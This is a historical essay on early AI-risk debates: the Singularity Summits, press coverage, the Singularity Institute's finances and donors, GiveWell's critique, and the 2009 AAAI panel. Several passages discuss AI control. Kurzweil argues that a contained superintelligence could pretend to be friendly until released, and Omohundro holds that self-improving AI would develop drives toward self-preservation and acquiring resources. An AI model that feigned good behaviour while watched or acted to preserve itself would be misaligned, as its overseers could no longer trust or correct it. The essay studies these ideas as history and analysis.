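|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007, San Francisco | 19 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| 2009, New York | 27 | 3 | 12 | 12 |

The classification of two 2009 talks in the last column is debatable. Chalmers discussed both mind uploading and how to contain a dangerous AI. Goertzel's title included the word "beneficial", but The New Atlantis (2009), a journal on technology and society, reported that his talk was about different ways to build AGI. Counting both as risk talks would raise that group to five, still less than half the number of hopeful talks.

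A cruder test, covering all seven years, is to look for "friendly", "risks" or "peril" in the titles on MIRI's list. Exactly one title a year contains any of these words, except in 2008, when none does.

The institute gave its own people good places on the programme. In 2009 Anna Salamon, one of its researchers, gave the first and last talks, and Yudkowsky spoke just before the end. Its publicity was more neutral. A press release on the Lifeboat Foundation's website described the institute as studying "the benefits and risks of advanced technologies" and introduced Kurzweil first among the selected speakers.

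### Friendliness as the headline

The libertarian magazine *Reason* made friendliness the main issue. In *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, its science correspondent, Ronald Bailey (2007), wrote in the second paragraph that the institute's chief goal was to make sure that any AI smarter than people would be friendly to them. The article then contrasted hopeful speakers with worried ones.

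Peter Voss, the founder of an AI company, asked the audience to imagine the equivalent of 100,000 scientists working on ageing around the clock. He thought AI would almost certainly arrive in less than ten years and quite likely in less than five. Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued that a self-improving AI would have four drives, toward efficiency, self-preservation, acquisition and creativity. He derived them by assuming that it would act as a perfectly rational economic agent. Whatever its goal, such an agent would benefit from more resources and have a reason to protect itself and, like the car-painting AI, its goal. It might therefore compete dangerously with people without being hostile to them. He proposed teaching it the highest human values, such as love and compassion.

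Several speakers accepted the problem but argued about the remedy. J. Storrs Hall, a nanotechnology researcher, thought fixed rules would fail, just as the Code of Hammurabi would if applied to the Enron fraud. He wanted developers to give their machines something like a conscience and to publish the source code for others to inspect. Yudkowsky asked what values the ancient Greeks would have built into an AI. A machine that enforced those values would have kept slavery. The example also raises a problem for Hall and Omohundro, because people today may be just as wrong about their highest values as the Greeks were.

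Bailey thought that no ban could permanently stop people from building AI in secret, and that governments with a monopoly on it might be as dangerous as the machines. He therefore told readers to hope for and support the institute's efforts "to create friendly AI first". He did not address whether a small nonprofit could do this first, or whether anybody knew how to make an AI friendly. But he did much more than report a curiosity, since he followed the reasoning, considered other policies and took a position.

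In *Will Our Robot Overlords Be Friendly?*, his article on the 2009 Summit, he described a disagreement between Chalmers and Kurzweil over containment. Chalmers suggested starting a self-improving AI inside a leak-proof computing environment, watching how it developed and releasing it only if it turned out to be nice. Kurzweil objected that people would have to look inside to find out, and that the AI would then become aware of them and, being much smarter, could pretend to be friendly until they released it.

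Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that a greater intelligence would always get around a lesser one. In New York he applied this general point to a specific safety plan. His objection is strong because watching a machine's behaviour is a poor test of its goals if the machine has a reason to behave well while people are watching. It was one of the better arguments for concern at the meeting, although Kurzweil was the best-known optimist there.

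Stephen Wolfram, the creator of the software Mathematica, expected AI to come from programs that search for new knowledge, according to Stuart Fox's report for *Popular Science*, which Ross excerpts. Wolfram thought this was a reason not to worry, because he saw no way that killing people would help such programs find knowledge. But Bostrom's example of a machine that turns the solar system into a calculating device is a counterexample, because the machine would use the matter that people are made of.

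### A show of hands

Thiel opened his 2009 talk by asking the audience which of seven scenarios worried them most. Bailey estimated the results by eye, and his figures add up to 110 percent. About 5 percent chose robots that kill everyone, 30 percent chose biological terrorism, and 25 percent chose a nuclear war that begins between Israel and Iran. Another 30 percent chose the singularity taking too long.

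Thiel shared this last fear. He argued that without rapid technological progress, rich countries would not grow fast enough to meet their needs, and Americans might have to save 40 percent of their incomes and retire at 80.

Salamon had opened the same conference by warning that a smarter machine might get rid of people because their matter was not arranged to best serve its goals. She compared controlling an intelligence explosion to putting a leash on an exploding atomic bomb. Each person was supposed to choose only their greatest worry, so the vote does not show that the other 95 percent thought AI was safe. But six times as many people chose a late singularity as chose a lethal one, even though the institute hosting the conference existed, according to Bailey, to prevent a lethal one.

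### Friendliness as one item among many

*The New Atlantis*'s reporter in New York was less impressed. The reporter's first post of the day called Salamon's opening speech a "fairly standard" account of promise and peril that emphasized the promise, and found neither of the first two talks worth much notice. The reporter named Chalmers, Thiel and Wolfram as the best of the conference.

Yudkowsky used his talk to list mistakes that people make in judging risk and apply them to human extinction, rather than to explain friendly AI. For example, nobody remembers an extinction, and people struggle to feel the difference between large numbers of deaths. He ended by asking why the country spent millions on football and so little on threats to its existence. The New Atlantis replied that people disagree about what the existential threats are and have to settle this through politics. It also argued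 that Yudkowsky's picture of human irrationality was too simple, and that a society that spent all its money on preventing extinction would lose sight of what it lived for.

The last reply exaggerates what Yudkowsky had asked for, because people can spend more on preventing extinction without giving up football. The first reply is better, and resembles Hibbard's complaint that the institute left out politics. None of the three replies concerns AI, but most of the talk did not either. It was a lecture on cognitive biases, and a reporter who knew nothing about the fixed-goal problem would not have learned about it there.

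Salamon's closing talk dealt more directly with the risk from AI. She put that risk at 7 percent and the number of lives affected at about 7 billion, which would mean 490 million expected deaths. She also worked out a value in dollars, and concluded that people should think "damn hard" about the benefits and risks and should fund AI research and the institute. The New Atlantis wrote that such estimates always had a touch of the absurd and called the talk a very underwhelming end to the event.

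In a final assessment, The New Atlantis complained that the conference had no overarching message. The organisers had treated it as a scientific meeting, with short technical talks in rapid succession, but most of the audience belonged to a movement and wanted to discuss its purpose. During the breaks people asked one another whether they had seen Ray. Kurzweil ran twenty minutes over when he commented on the first day's talks. The New Atlantis compared him to a king descending after the play to give his judgment.

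Other coverage was similarly mixed. Popular Science's *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009) said the first talks gave its reporter "plenty of reasons to worry". Michael Vassar, then the institute's president, told Flavorwire (2009) that people after the singularity would be as powerless as jellyfish are today. Koski's *The Singularity Summit Was Near; It Has Now Come and Gone* (2009) led with thinking computers, immortality and nanorobots, and noted that casual references to Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films, were common. Glenn Derene of *Popular Mechanics* promised to unplug any computer that began improving itself and take a baseball bat to it.

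By 2012 the hopes had reached the headline of Mic's article, *Human Immortality*. It opened with a string of quotations from speakers, and the last, after one about re-engineering the human genome, was that solving friendly AI was the key to saving the world. *Reason* was thus unusual in treating friendliness as the main issue. Most other reporters heard the warning but presented it as one of the weekend's many strange ideas.

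### The sale

In December 2012 the institute sold the conference. Luke Muehlhauser, by then its executive director, wrote in the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) that for twelve years it had focused largely on building a movement, through the Summit and the forum LessWrong. He said it now had enough supporters to find qualified researchers and would spend much more of its money on research. Most of the proceeds went into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team".

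The same newsletter announced that Hibbard, who had protested about the institute's conference six years earlier, had won its $1,000 prize for a paper on avoiding unintended AI behaviour and had joined as a research associate.

The buyer, Kurzweil's Singularity University, also acquired the name. It planned a larger Summit with tracks that followed its own courses, from AI and robotics to energy, medicine, entrepreneurship and design (Singularity University, 2012). The listed tracks did not include safety. Muehlhauser observed that the meaning of "singularity" had broadened since 2000, and in January 2013 the institute changed its own name to avoid confusion with the university (MIRI, 2013). Its safety researchers took the proceeds of the sale and turned to mathematics.

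### One ideology or two?

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres treat the two groups on the Summit stage as halves of a single ideology. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism is close to extropianism, and rationalism here means the community around Yudkowsky that tries to improve people's reasoning. Effective altruists try to do the most good on the basis of evidence, and longtermists give great weight to the distant future. Gebru and Torres trace the effort to build AGI to the twentieth-century eugenics movement and argue that supporters of AGI use the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

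Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, takes up their claim that utopia and apocalypse belong together. A technology powerful enough to create a paradise could also destroy humanity, and on this account the threat makes believers want to build it first rather than deterring them. This describes the early institute quite well. Hibbard thought Yudkowsky intended to build it first, and Bailey recommended doing so.

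Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, finds the connection in Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which would count it as an existential catastrophe if humanity lived on sustainably and fairly but never reached technological maturity. Fear of existential risk then includes fear of missing utopia. Thiel's seventh scenario, in which the singularity takes too long, is a milder version of the same worry. It was among the most popular choices in the room.

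Goertzel was the institute's director of research in 2009, according to Flavorwire. In 2006 he had promised a positive singularity within ten years if people really tried, and by 2009 he had shortened that to seven. Yudkowsky gave the talk on giant risks at the 2009 Summit and spoke on "positive futurism" the next year.

Torres also gives a history of the fear in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, in which the utopian vision comes first and some believers begin to worry that the plan may backfire as AGI gets closer. Yudkowsky's views did change in this order, since he was hopeful in 1996 and began to doubt in 2000. But the worry did not depend on progress in AI. AGI was not visibly close in 2000, or when Bostrom spoke about existential risks at the first Summit, and I. J. Good had mentioned both utopia and extermination in 1959.

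Critics of the TESCREAL label accept that the groups it covers share premises but deny that they share a doctrine. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, yet both assume that AI will largely determine the future and that minds descended from humanity should spread through space. Brennan adds that people can worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. David Wood, a futurist who had blogged about Salamon's talk in 2009, argued in Mindplex Magazine's *Against Contractionism* that the term lets its users blame everyone in the supposed bundle for the worst traits of anyone in it.

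Scholars who group the two sides together do so to different degrees. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) lists Kurzweil beside Yudkowsky among those who warn of disaster, which blurs a large difference in emphasis, although Grba concedes that the study of existential risk is not monolithic. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) make the narrower and more defensible claim that hopeful and fearful experts both assume AGI is coming and will transform society, an expectation that goes back to the singularity movement. By contrast, *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) treats MIRI as the opponent of those who want to accelerate AI, because MIRI now calls for strict limits and global coordination. The study also notes that MIRI still expects a better future if humanity first secures its survival.

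The Summit programmes fit Fisher and Severini's version best. Speakers who disagreed about almost everything else argued over how to make a superintelligent machine safe or useful, and only a few, such as Norvig, questioned whether technological progress was accelerating as the others assumed. Nearly all the members of the institute who feared the singularity also hoped for it, but many people in the audience seem to have hoped for it without much fear. Because hope didn't always come with fear, Anissimov had to explain himself to Werking, and Salamon's job was harder.

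The charge that talk of safety served to evade accountability has less support in these years. The institute had no AI product to be held accountable for. The closest evidence is Hibbard's observation that nobody on the 2006 programme would argue for public regulation. But Yudkowsky's dislike of regulation was sincere and long-standing, and the organisers gave Hughes a speaking slot a year later.

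## Donors and the Singularity Institute, 2000 to 2012

The Singularity Institute depended on donations, so its accounts give a rough measure of how much people would pay for work on friendly AI. In 2010, ten years after its founding, the institute spent only about $645,000, less than a third of the $2 million prize that DARPA, an American military research agency, gave Stanford in 2005 for winning its desert race for driverless cars.

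A few wealthy people supplied much of the institute's money. GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors, considered the institute from 2010. It agreed that AI posed enormous risks but declined to recommend the institute.

### The accounts

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000 with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute stated on its tax forms until 2006 that its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In April 2001, *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!* (Yudkowsky, 2001) announced that the institute could accept tax-deductible donations. Early donors were therefore funding an attempt to build such an AI as well as research on making it safe.

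Brandon Reinhart, a LessWrong reader who had never given the institute money, went through its tax filings for 2002 to 2009 and published the results as *SIAI* (2011). In the first few years, the institute paid Yudkowsky through grants for AI research. At the end of 2004 it had about $32,000. In the winter of 2005 to 2006, Peter Thiel offered to match donations up to $100,000, and income began to rise noticeably. In 2007, gifts of $125,000 from Thiel, $123,000 from Robert Zahra and $75,000 from Brian Cartmell made up most of the year's donations.

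The institute took in more than it spent in every year except 2008, when it seems to have used up money left over from 2007. It relied on large gifts rather than many small ones. Reinhart had expected the opposite on both points. The institute did not have enough in reserve to run for a year, and losing one or two large donors would have forced it to cut back.

In 2009 the institute reported a theft of $118,803, nearly 19 percent of that year's gross receipts of $631,794. One reader of Reinhart's post called the theft embarrassing for a group that taught people to think more clearly. Another replied that the institute had pressed criminal charges and let board members check its bank accounts online. By then the board consisted of Yudkowsky, the institute's president Michael Vassar and three major recent donors.

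Reinhart decided to donate after finishing the analysis, and MIRI's *Top Contributors* credits Reinhart with $50,050 in all.

Income grew quickly after 2009, as the tax data in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* show.

| Year | Total income | Donations | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $914,898 | $756,002 | $644,669 |
| 2011 | $946,356 | $664,211 | $955,744 |
| 2012 | $1,633,946 | $1,006,055 | $1,314,099 |

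Most of the remaining income in 2010 and 2011 came from programmes such as the Summit. The 2012 total also includes $332,324 from asset sales, in the year the institute sold the Summit.

In February 2011 the institute's staff gave lower figures to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell. According to Karnofsky's notes, they said the institute spent around $500,000 a year and had received $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Thiel. His gift was between 36 and 50 percent of income on the staff's figures and 27 percent of the total the institute reported for 2010, so the institute depended heavily on him by either measure. The staff's figures were rough estimates and may have left out most of the Summit's income and costs, which nearly cancelled out.

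Thiel's reasons for giving are less clear than the amounts. At the 2009 Summit he named slow technological progress as his greatest worry, and the institute had promised both to make AI safe and to bring the singularity's benefits sooner. His donations show that he took the institute seriously, but not how much of the money he meant for preventing a disaster.

### What the money bought

Salaries were modest for the San Francisco Bay Area. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 a year, Vassar $60,000, the chief operating officer Amy Willey $50,000 and Anna Salamon $36,000. A programme for visiting fellows cost another $15,000 a month, mostly to house and feed young researchers while they worked on the institute's problems.

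Only part of this work concerned friendly AI. Yudkowsky was writing two books on rationality. Vassar was planning a panel of experts to make sense of confusing research on subjects such as nutrition, partly to show that the institute's members were good at reasoning. The fellows were trying to model friendliness, but also thinking about why humanity has seen no sign of alien civilisations. Other researchers wrote papers for academic conferences, in the hope of improving the institute's standing.

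The main technical question was how to build a machine that could keep rewriting its own program while keeping the same overall goal. The staff said they were still laying the groundwork for a team that could build a friendly AI, and that the team might eventually cost several million dollars a year.

Karnofsky asked the institute's representatives whether much more money would let them do much more. They said they had no immediate plans for it, apart from possibly upgrading their living and working space and funding Vassar's panel. Money was therefore not the only constraint on friendly AI research in 2011. The institute also lacked a research programme that could readily absorb more money, and people to carry it out. It began to address this in a plan from the same year, in which it proposed to hire more researchers to work on open problems in friendly AI theory.

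### "Many laugh off such discussion"

Karnofsky first gave his opinion of the institute in a short post on GiveWell's blog in 2010, after several readers had asked about it. He wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, that managing them deserved serious discussion, and that "it's a shame that many laugh off such discussion". But he did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors. He planned to attend that year's Summit and was willing to change his mind in either direction.

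Some readers thought these opinions were inconsistent. If human extinction is at stake, even a tiny reduction in its probability seems worth more than anything an ordinary charity can do. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who later worked for Open Philanthropy, the funder that grew out of GiveWell, defended a version of this argument in the comments. He compared donating to voting in an American swing state, which few people would call irrational even though a single vote has roughly a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election.

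If a donor's effort has a 1 in 10 million chance of lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point, the expected reduction in risk is one in a billion. With about seven billion people alive, that would save an expected seven lives, not counting future generations. Beckstead found it plausible that a lifetime of effective donations could achieve this.

Karnofsky objected to making a large investment based on a story with no serious empirical support, merely because he could not assign it a low enough probability. He called this Pascal's Mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money and promises an astronomically large reward. The stranger can always offset the victim's doubt by naming a larger reward. Karnofsky did not object to small probabilities as such. He said he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he had confidence in the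 figures.

Beckstead answered that a person who cannot give an exact probability may still be sure that it exceeds some minimum. For example, he could not say how likely the copper market was to do very well in thirty years, but he would put the odds at at least one in a thousand.

This is a good argument about the danger from AI, since someone can be confident that the danger is not negligible without having an exact estimate. It works less well for a donation, because a donation can also do harm. Another reader, Ian Turner, asked what would happen if a charity brought about the end of life while trying to prevent it. This was a reasonable question about an institute that had set out to build a self-improving AI. A donor who is sure that the institute has at least a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction also needs to know that it has a smaller chance of causing it.

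Karnofsky thought most supporters of charities working on existential risk gave too little weight to tangible results, which let people check whether they are right. But he added that "most non-supporters seem overly dismissive to me".

### Doubts about the team

By February 2011 Karnofsky agreed with many of the institute's most controversial opinions. He told the staff that unfriendly AI was an existential risk, and that a friendly AI would do immense good if somebody could build it first, but he doubted that the institute's work would help. He said that the well-known people who ought to be able to judge its arguments mostly ignored them, and that the experts he knew tended to disagree with the institute for the same reasons he did. Many impressive people had spoken at the Summit, but few had endorsed the institute's ability to carry out its mission.

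The staff pointed to Thiel and to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. They said Tallinn had spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas, found none and become a donor. Karnofsky said a conversation with Tallinn might change his mind. He too had seen few decisive answers to the institute's arguments, but he thought this might be because the people best able to answer them were not paying attention.

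The lack of a rebuttal is strong evidence for an argument only if capable people have tried to rebut it. An unnamed researcher who told *Wired* in 2001 to call back when there was running code had not tried to do so.

Karnofsky wanted to see an achievement that outsiders could recognise, such as a patent, a respected publication or a successful product. He argued that if the institute had rare insight into general intelligence, it should be able to make money from something harmless like speech recognition or translation. The staff replied that publishing knowledge useful for building AGI could be dangerous, because somebody might use it to build an unfriendly AI first. They also said they had often changed direction. For instance, Yudkowsky had begun a programming language called Flare but then decided it was the wrong problem to work on.

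The institute's worry about publishing was consistent with its beliefs, but it made the institute nearly impossible to evaluate, because outsiders couldn't tell whether it was keeping valuable discoveries secret or had made none. Karnofsky's suggestion that it build harmless products would have helped, although being good at writing translation software is only weak evidence of being good at making machines safe.

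Both Karnofsky and the institute's staff rejected the argument that a tiny probability of a huge benefit was enough to justify supporting the institute. Karnofsky said he would not endorse it without a credible team and a workable approach. Asked again in January 2012, he said his opinion had not changed since 2010.

### Tools and agents

In May 2012 Karnofsky published a long critique, "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute", on LessWrong, the institute's own forum. Most of his earlier criticism had been about the organisation, but this time he also questioned its account of the problem, arguing mainly that it had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

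His example of a tool was Google Maps. It is far better than a person at planning a route, but it only displays the route, and the driver decides whether to take it. A more general tool would work out which action best served some aim, then show its user that action, its likely consequences and the alternatives. An agent would make the same calculation and carry out the action itself.

A tool that only suggested plans would remove the danger from several of the standard examples. If Wiener's factory owner asked how to produce as many bottles as possible, the tool would give him a plan, and he could notice that nobody was going to buy the bottles before he carried it out. Bostrom's mathematical machine would suggest turning the solar system into a calculating device, and the mathematician would reject the suggestion.

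Karnofsky thought people would probably build powerful tools before powerful agents, since most software already worked as a tool. People could then use the tools to study the dangers of agents. If so, a theory of friendliness worked out in advance for an all-powerful agent might be unnecessary, or might fit the wrong kind of machine.

He also objected that an AI built to maximise a supposedly friendly goal would be extremely dangerous even if experts had checked the theory, because a single mistake could be disastrous, with no chance to correct it. He further argued that the institute's scenario required many separate things to be true. For example, research done years ahead would have to fit the eventual design, and the builders would have to know about it and use it. Five such conditions, each with an even chance given the ones before it, have a combined probability of about 3 percent.

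Yudkowsky replied in June that Google Maps is a misleadingly easy case because everyone agrees on what makes a route good, and a driver can understand the answer at a glance. A plan for curing a disease might have thousands of consequences, and the machine would have to choose which to mention. Doing that well would require knowing what people care about, which is a large part of the friendliness problem. The machine might also select plans that look good to the person reading them, whether or not they are good.

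He denied that the institute had overlooked an obvious solution. Researchers had already discussed AIs that only answer questions, usually called oracles, and others had proposed many ways to make AI safe. He thought that assessing such proposals properly was a full-time job, and that this was a reason to have specialists in friendly AI.

Yudkowsky's reply shows that a tool can be dangerous, but not that it is as dangerous as an agent. A person who receives a bad plan can still spot the mistake, ask a second question or consult someone else. Nobody can do so when a fast machine acts on the plan at once, as in his own comic scene about the American Midwest. His objection is strongest for plans so complicated that people would approve them without understanding them.

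A separate difficulty is that a tool is easy to turn into an agent. Anyone with a machine that reliably recommends the best action can write a short program to carry out its recommendations. Companies also have a motive to do so, because waiting for a person to approve each step is slow. Vinge had made the same point about safety rules in 1993.

Karnofsky was largely right that AI tools would come before agents. The chatbots that became popular in the early 2020s mostly answered questions and left it to people to act on the answers. Developers soon connected the same models to web browsers, email and programming software, and the leading systems now work as agents that complete long tasks with little supervision. People had a few years to study capable systems before those systems could do much by themselves, which was part of what Karnofsky had hoped for. But they did not keep AI as a tool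 once agents became useful, so somebody still had to work out how to make agents safe.

Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, answered the criticism of the organisation in July 2012. He accepted much of it and listed improvements in planning, bookkeeping and openness. He could do so without giving up any of the institute's beliefs about AI, which did not depend on how well it was run. The tool argument was a greater threat because, if correct, it would have made much of the institute's research unnecessary.

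### The critic becomes the funder

By August 2015, GiveWell had approached senior computer scientists and attended a conference on the risks of advanced AI, looking for people with sophisticated arguments that the risks were not worth preparing for. In *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), GiveWell called the arguments it found largely unconvincing and favoured preparing for the risks, despite extreme uncertainty about them. It agreed that many critics were attacking the wrong claim, for example by discussing conscious machines with negative emotions instead of machines that faithfully pursue a badly specified goal.

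GiveWell still thought that advanced tools might come before agents and change the situation a great deal. But it now treated this as one uncertainty among several, along with when advanced AI would arrive and how quickly it would improve.

GiveWell also took encouragement from a 2015 open letter in which prominent AI researchers called for work on making AI "robust and beneficial". It was unsure whether the signatories were endorsing research on loss of control. If they were, GiveWell saw a reason to take the problem more seriously. If they were not, it concluded that the people best placed to examine the problem might be failing to do so, which it also saw as a reason for concern. The second inference is weaker, because a lack of expert attention makes a problem a better place to spend money if the problem is real, but is little evidence that it is real.

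More money had also become available. GiveWell estimated that the institute and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford each had an annual budget of about $1 million. Elon Musk had just given $10 million to another nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, to distribute to researchers.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, began as a joint project of GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures. It gave the institute, by then renamed MIRI, $500,000 in 2016 and $3.75 million in 2017. In 2020 it awarded $7.7 million over two years, nearly six times what the institute had spent in 2012. By April 2026 its total on MIRI's list of contributors was $15.9 million, compared with $1.6 million from Thiel's foundation. Totals for recent donors can include matching funds, but the difference is too large for that to matter much.

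Longterm Wiki's *Longtermist Funders* estimates that Coefficient Giving has directed $336 million to AI safety, including about $50 million in 2024. MIRI received roughly a twentieth of the total.

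## The AAAI panel of 2009 and the surveys of AI researchers

AI researchers had given the subject some attention before 2011, when Holden Karnofsky told the Singularity Institute that the people best able to judge its arguments mostly ignored them. In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, convened twenty-five researchers to consider the long-term future of AI, including the fear that people might lose control of it. The panel's chairs reported "overall skepticism" about that outcome.

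In several surveys from the same period, researchers estimated dates and probabilities. The panel and the surveys are the best evidence of what AI researchers thought before the deep learning boom, but their results depend heavily on who took part.

### Why the association called a panel

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, set up the panel while he was AAAI's president and chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University. Horvitz felt that "sooner or later we would have to make some sort of statement" about intelligent machines because people outside the field were growing louder about them, according to The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009). He thought some technologists' ideas were replacing religion and resembled the Rapture, the belief that God will take faithful Christians up to heaven.

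Kurzweil may have done more than the advocates of friendly AI to bring the panel about. In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) wrote that some panelists saw a sense of urgency among non-experts. Their example was Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, both the book and a forthcoming film. They did not mention the Singularity Institute or friendly AI.

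AAAI asked the panel to review and respond to concerns about "loss of human control of computer-based intelligences", and to consider whether guidelines for research or limits on autonomous systems would be useful. Its brief cited I. J. Good on the intelligence explosion, Vinge on the singularity, and Asimov's laws. A blogger who had found the press account of the panel rather dull copied the brief into a post, *Imagining the Singularity in 1965…* (2009), and added, "They're taking this seriously. I'm impressed."

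The panelists were established researchers. They included Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team that won a desert race for driverless cars; the machine-learning researchers Tom Mitchell and Andrew Ng; and the British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. None of them worked for the Singularity Institute.

The twenty-five panelists divided into three subgroups. David McAllester, who worked on machine learning in Chicago, chaired the one on the pace of progress and the control of AI. Milind Tambe's subgroup dealt with disruptive advances that might come sooner, and David Waltz's with ethics and law. After several months of email and telephone calls, panelists met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast.

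### What the panel concluded

McAllester's subgroup reviewed earlier writing about the intelligence explosion and attempts to write rules for autonomous machines, some of which were like more formal versions of Asimov's laws. Its members were sceptical about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". They thought that futurists, science-fiction writers and the public focused on radical outcomes and overlooked the ordinary benefits and difficulties of using AI.

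Horvitz and Selman described these radical outcomes as a spectrum, with utopia at one end and fear of machines that escape control at the other. They named Kurzweil as the best-known proponent of the utopian view and attributed the fear to unnamed people influenced by popular novels and films. They added that both visions frighten people because both involve drastic change and often a loss of control.

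Grouping the hope and the fear together made some sense, since a person who doubts that machines will ever improve themselves explosively has a reason to doubt both. The same people also often held both views at the Singularity Summits. But the report's description traces the hope to an author and the fear to films, and it leaves out the arguments for the fear. Good and Vinge had given reasons for it, and the panel's own brief cited them.

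The panel wanted to address these concerns with more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems, so that they would produce fewer surprises. Some panelists also wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and distinguish its possible forms, to help people judge how likely and risky each one was. The subgroup also suggested outreach to explain the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and to direct attention to more immediate practical problems.

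The last two suggestions are in tension. Some panelists thought the field still needed technical work to find out how likely an intelligence explosion was, while the subgroup proposed telling the public that it was unlikely. A scientist can reasonably hold a provisional opinion and want to test it, but a public campaign would have had to explain how provisional it was.

The support for verification was closer to what the advocates of friendly AI wanted, though it would have covered only part of their problem. Verification usually means proving that a program meets its specification. Wiener's bottle factory would pass such a test, since it does exactly what its owner specified. Studying a system's full range of behaviour might reveal the unsold bottles in advance, but only if somebody thought to check demand for them.

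The other subgroups had more concrete proposals. They wanted machines that could explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties to people, and smoother ways of passing control between a person and a machine. They also recommended research on malicious software that might learn about its victims over a long period and then attack them. As far as the chairs knew, nobody had built such software yet, but the panel thought it wise to prepare "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts". The advocates of friendly AI wanted people to prepare in a similar way for machines that could redesign themselves, though these were far harder to imagine in 2009 than malicious software.

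### The missing reasons

The subgroup wanted scientists to share "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists in this realm", but the interim report does not give that rationale. A final report was still to come in August 2009, and it had not appeared when a publisher reprinted the interim report in a book in 2012. AAAI's website has the interim report, the slides from a briefing and a link to the newspaper story, but no final report.

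Horvitz and Selman hinted at their reasoning when they compared their meeting with the conference that biologists held at Asilomar in 1975. The biologists had recently learned to alter genetic material and had paused some experiments because of the danger. AI, by contrast, had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and its researchers called the pace somewhat disappointing. That pace is a sensible reason to expect that intelligent machines are a long way off, but it gives no reason to think that people could control them once they existed.

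In an interview about the virtual receptionists he was developing, Horvitz said that expecting one of them to lead to a machine that takes over the world was like expecting a kite to evolve into a 747 on its own. This is a good reply to the fear that a receptionist program would become dangerous by itself, but Good and Yudkowsky were worried about machines that people would build on purpose. Engineers took only 66 years to get from the Wright brothers' first powered aeroplane to the 747. When the interviewer asked whether he thought the singularity was ridiculous, Horvitz said no and admitted to "mixed feelings".

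McAllester openly disagreed with his own subgroup's conclusion. At the end of July 2009 he talked to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, who described the conversation in a blog post, *The Singularity* (2009). McAllester expected that people would first be able to converse easily with computers, and would notice this when automated help lines became helpful. An "AI Chain Reaction", his name for an intelligence explosion, would come later. He would not commit to a date for the chain reaction, but said it could happen within a couple of decades and would definitely happen eventually.

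Somebody later emailed McAllester, the panel's most senior member on the question of control, to ask whether the panel had made progress in sharing its rationale. He replied that many people had supported the wording, but that he personally thought a chain reaction (an intelligence explosion) in the next few decades "should not be dismissed". He added, "I am trying my very hardest to make it happen."

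The word "overall" in the interim report presumably allowed for people like McAllester, but it did not show how many there were. He also had no part in the public briefing, an hour-long session at a large AI conference in July. The programme entry, IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), lists the chairs of the other two subgroups among the speakers, but not him.

Fortnow thought the singularity would never come, because people have a self-awareness and a way of reasoning that no machine could have. One reader compared him with the nineteenth-century chemists who believed that nobody could make organic compounds in a laboratory. Without the panelists' reasons for their scepticism, we can't tell whether faster progress should have changed their minds. It should have if they were sceptical only because progress was slow, but not if they agreed with Fortnow.

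The 2012 book printed comments on the report. Vinge agreed that better collaboration between people and machines was important, but thought nobody needed to "cry in the wilderness" because more and more people would join the effort, mostly for happy reasons. Itamar Arel, an AI researcher, thought the report reflected the field's frustration at the lack of a breakthrough. He thought one might come from studies of the brain and mentioned deep learning as an example. He warned that dismissing the more radical scenarios might prove a historic mistake.

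The panel came closer to giving a reasoned answer than any other group of mainstream researchers had by 2009, since its members read the arguments and discussed them for months. But they published their conclusion without their reasoning, so nobody outside the panel could check it.

### The story in the New York Times

Most people who heard of the panel learned about it from a front-page *New York Times* story, which appeared online on 25 July 2009, a few weeks before the interim report. Newspapers were beginning to cover AI more at the time. The headline said that scientists were worried machines might outsmart people. According to the opening paragraphs, advances in AI had impressed and alarmed a group of computer scientists, who were debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control.

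The story and the interim report open so differently that they are hard to recognise as accounts of the same meeting. The report begins with the panelists' "deep enthusiasm and optimism" about AI. The newspaper wrote that the group had deliberately evoked the biologists' conference of 1975 by choosing Asilomar. Horvitz and Selman conceded some symbolism, but wrote that they had chosen it mainly because it was "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting".

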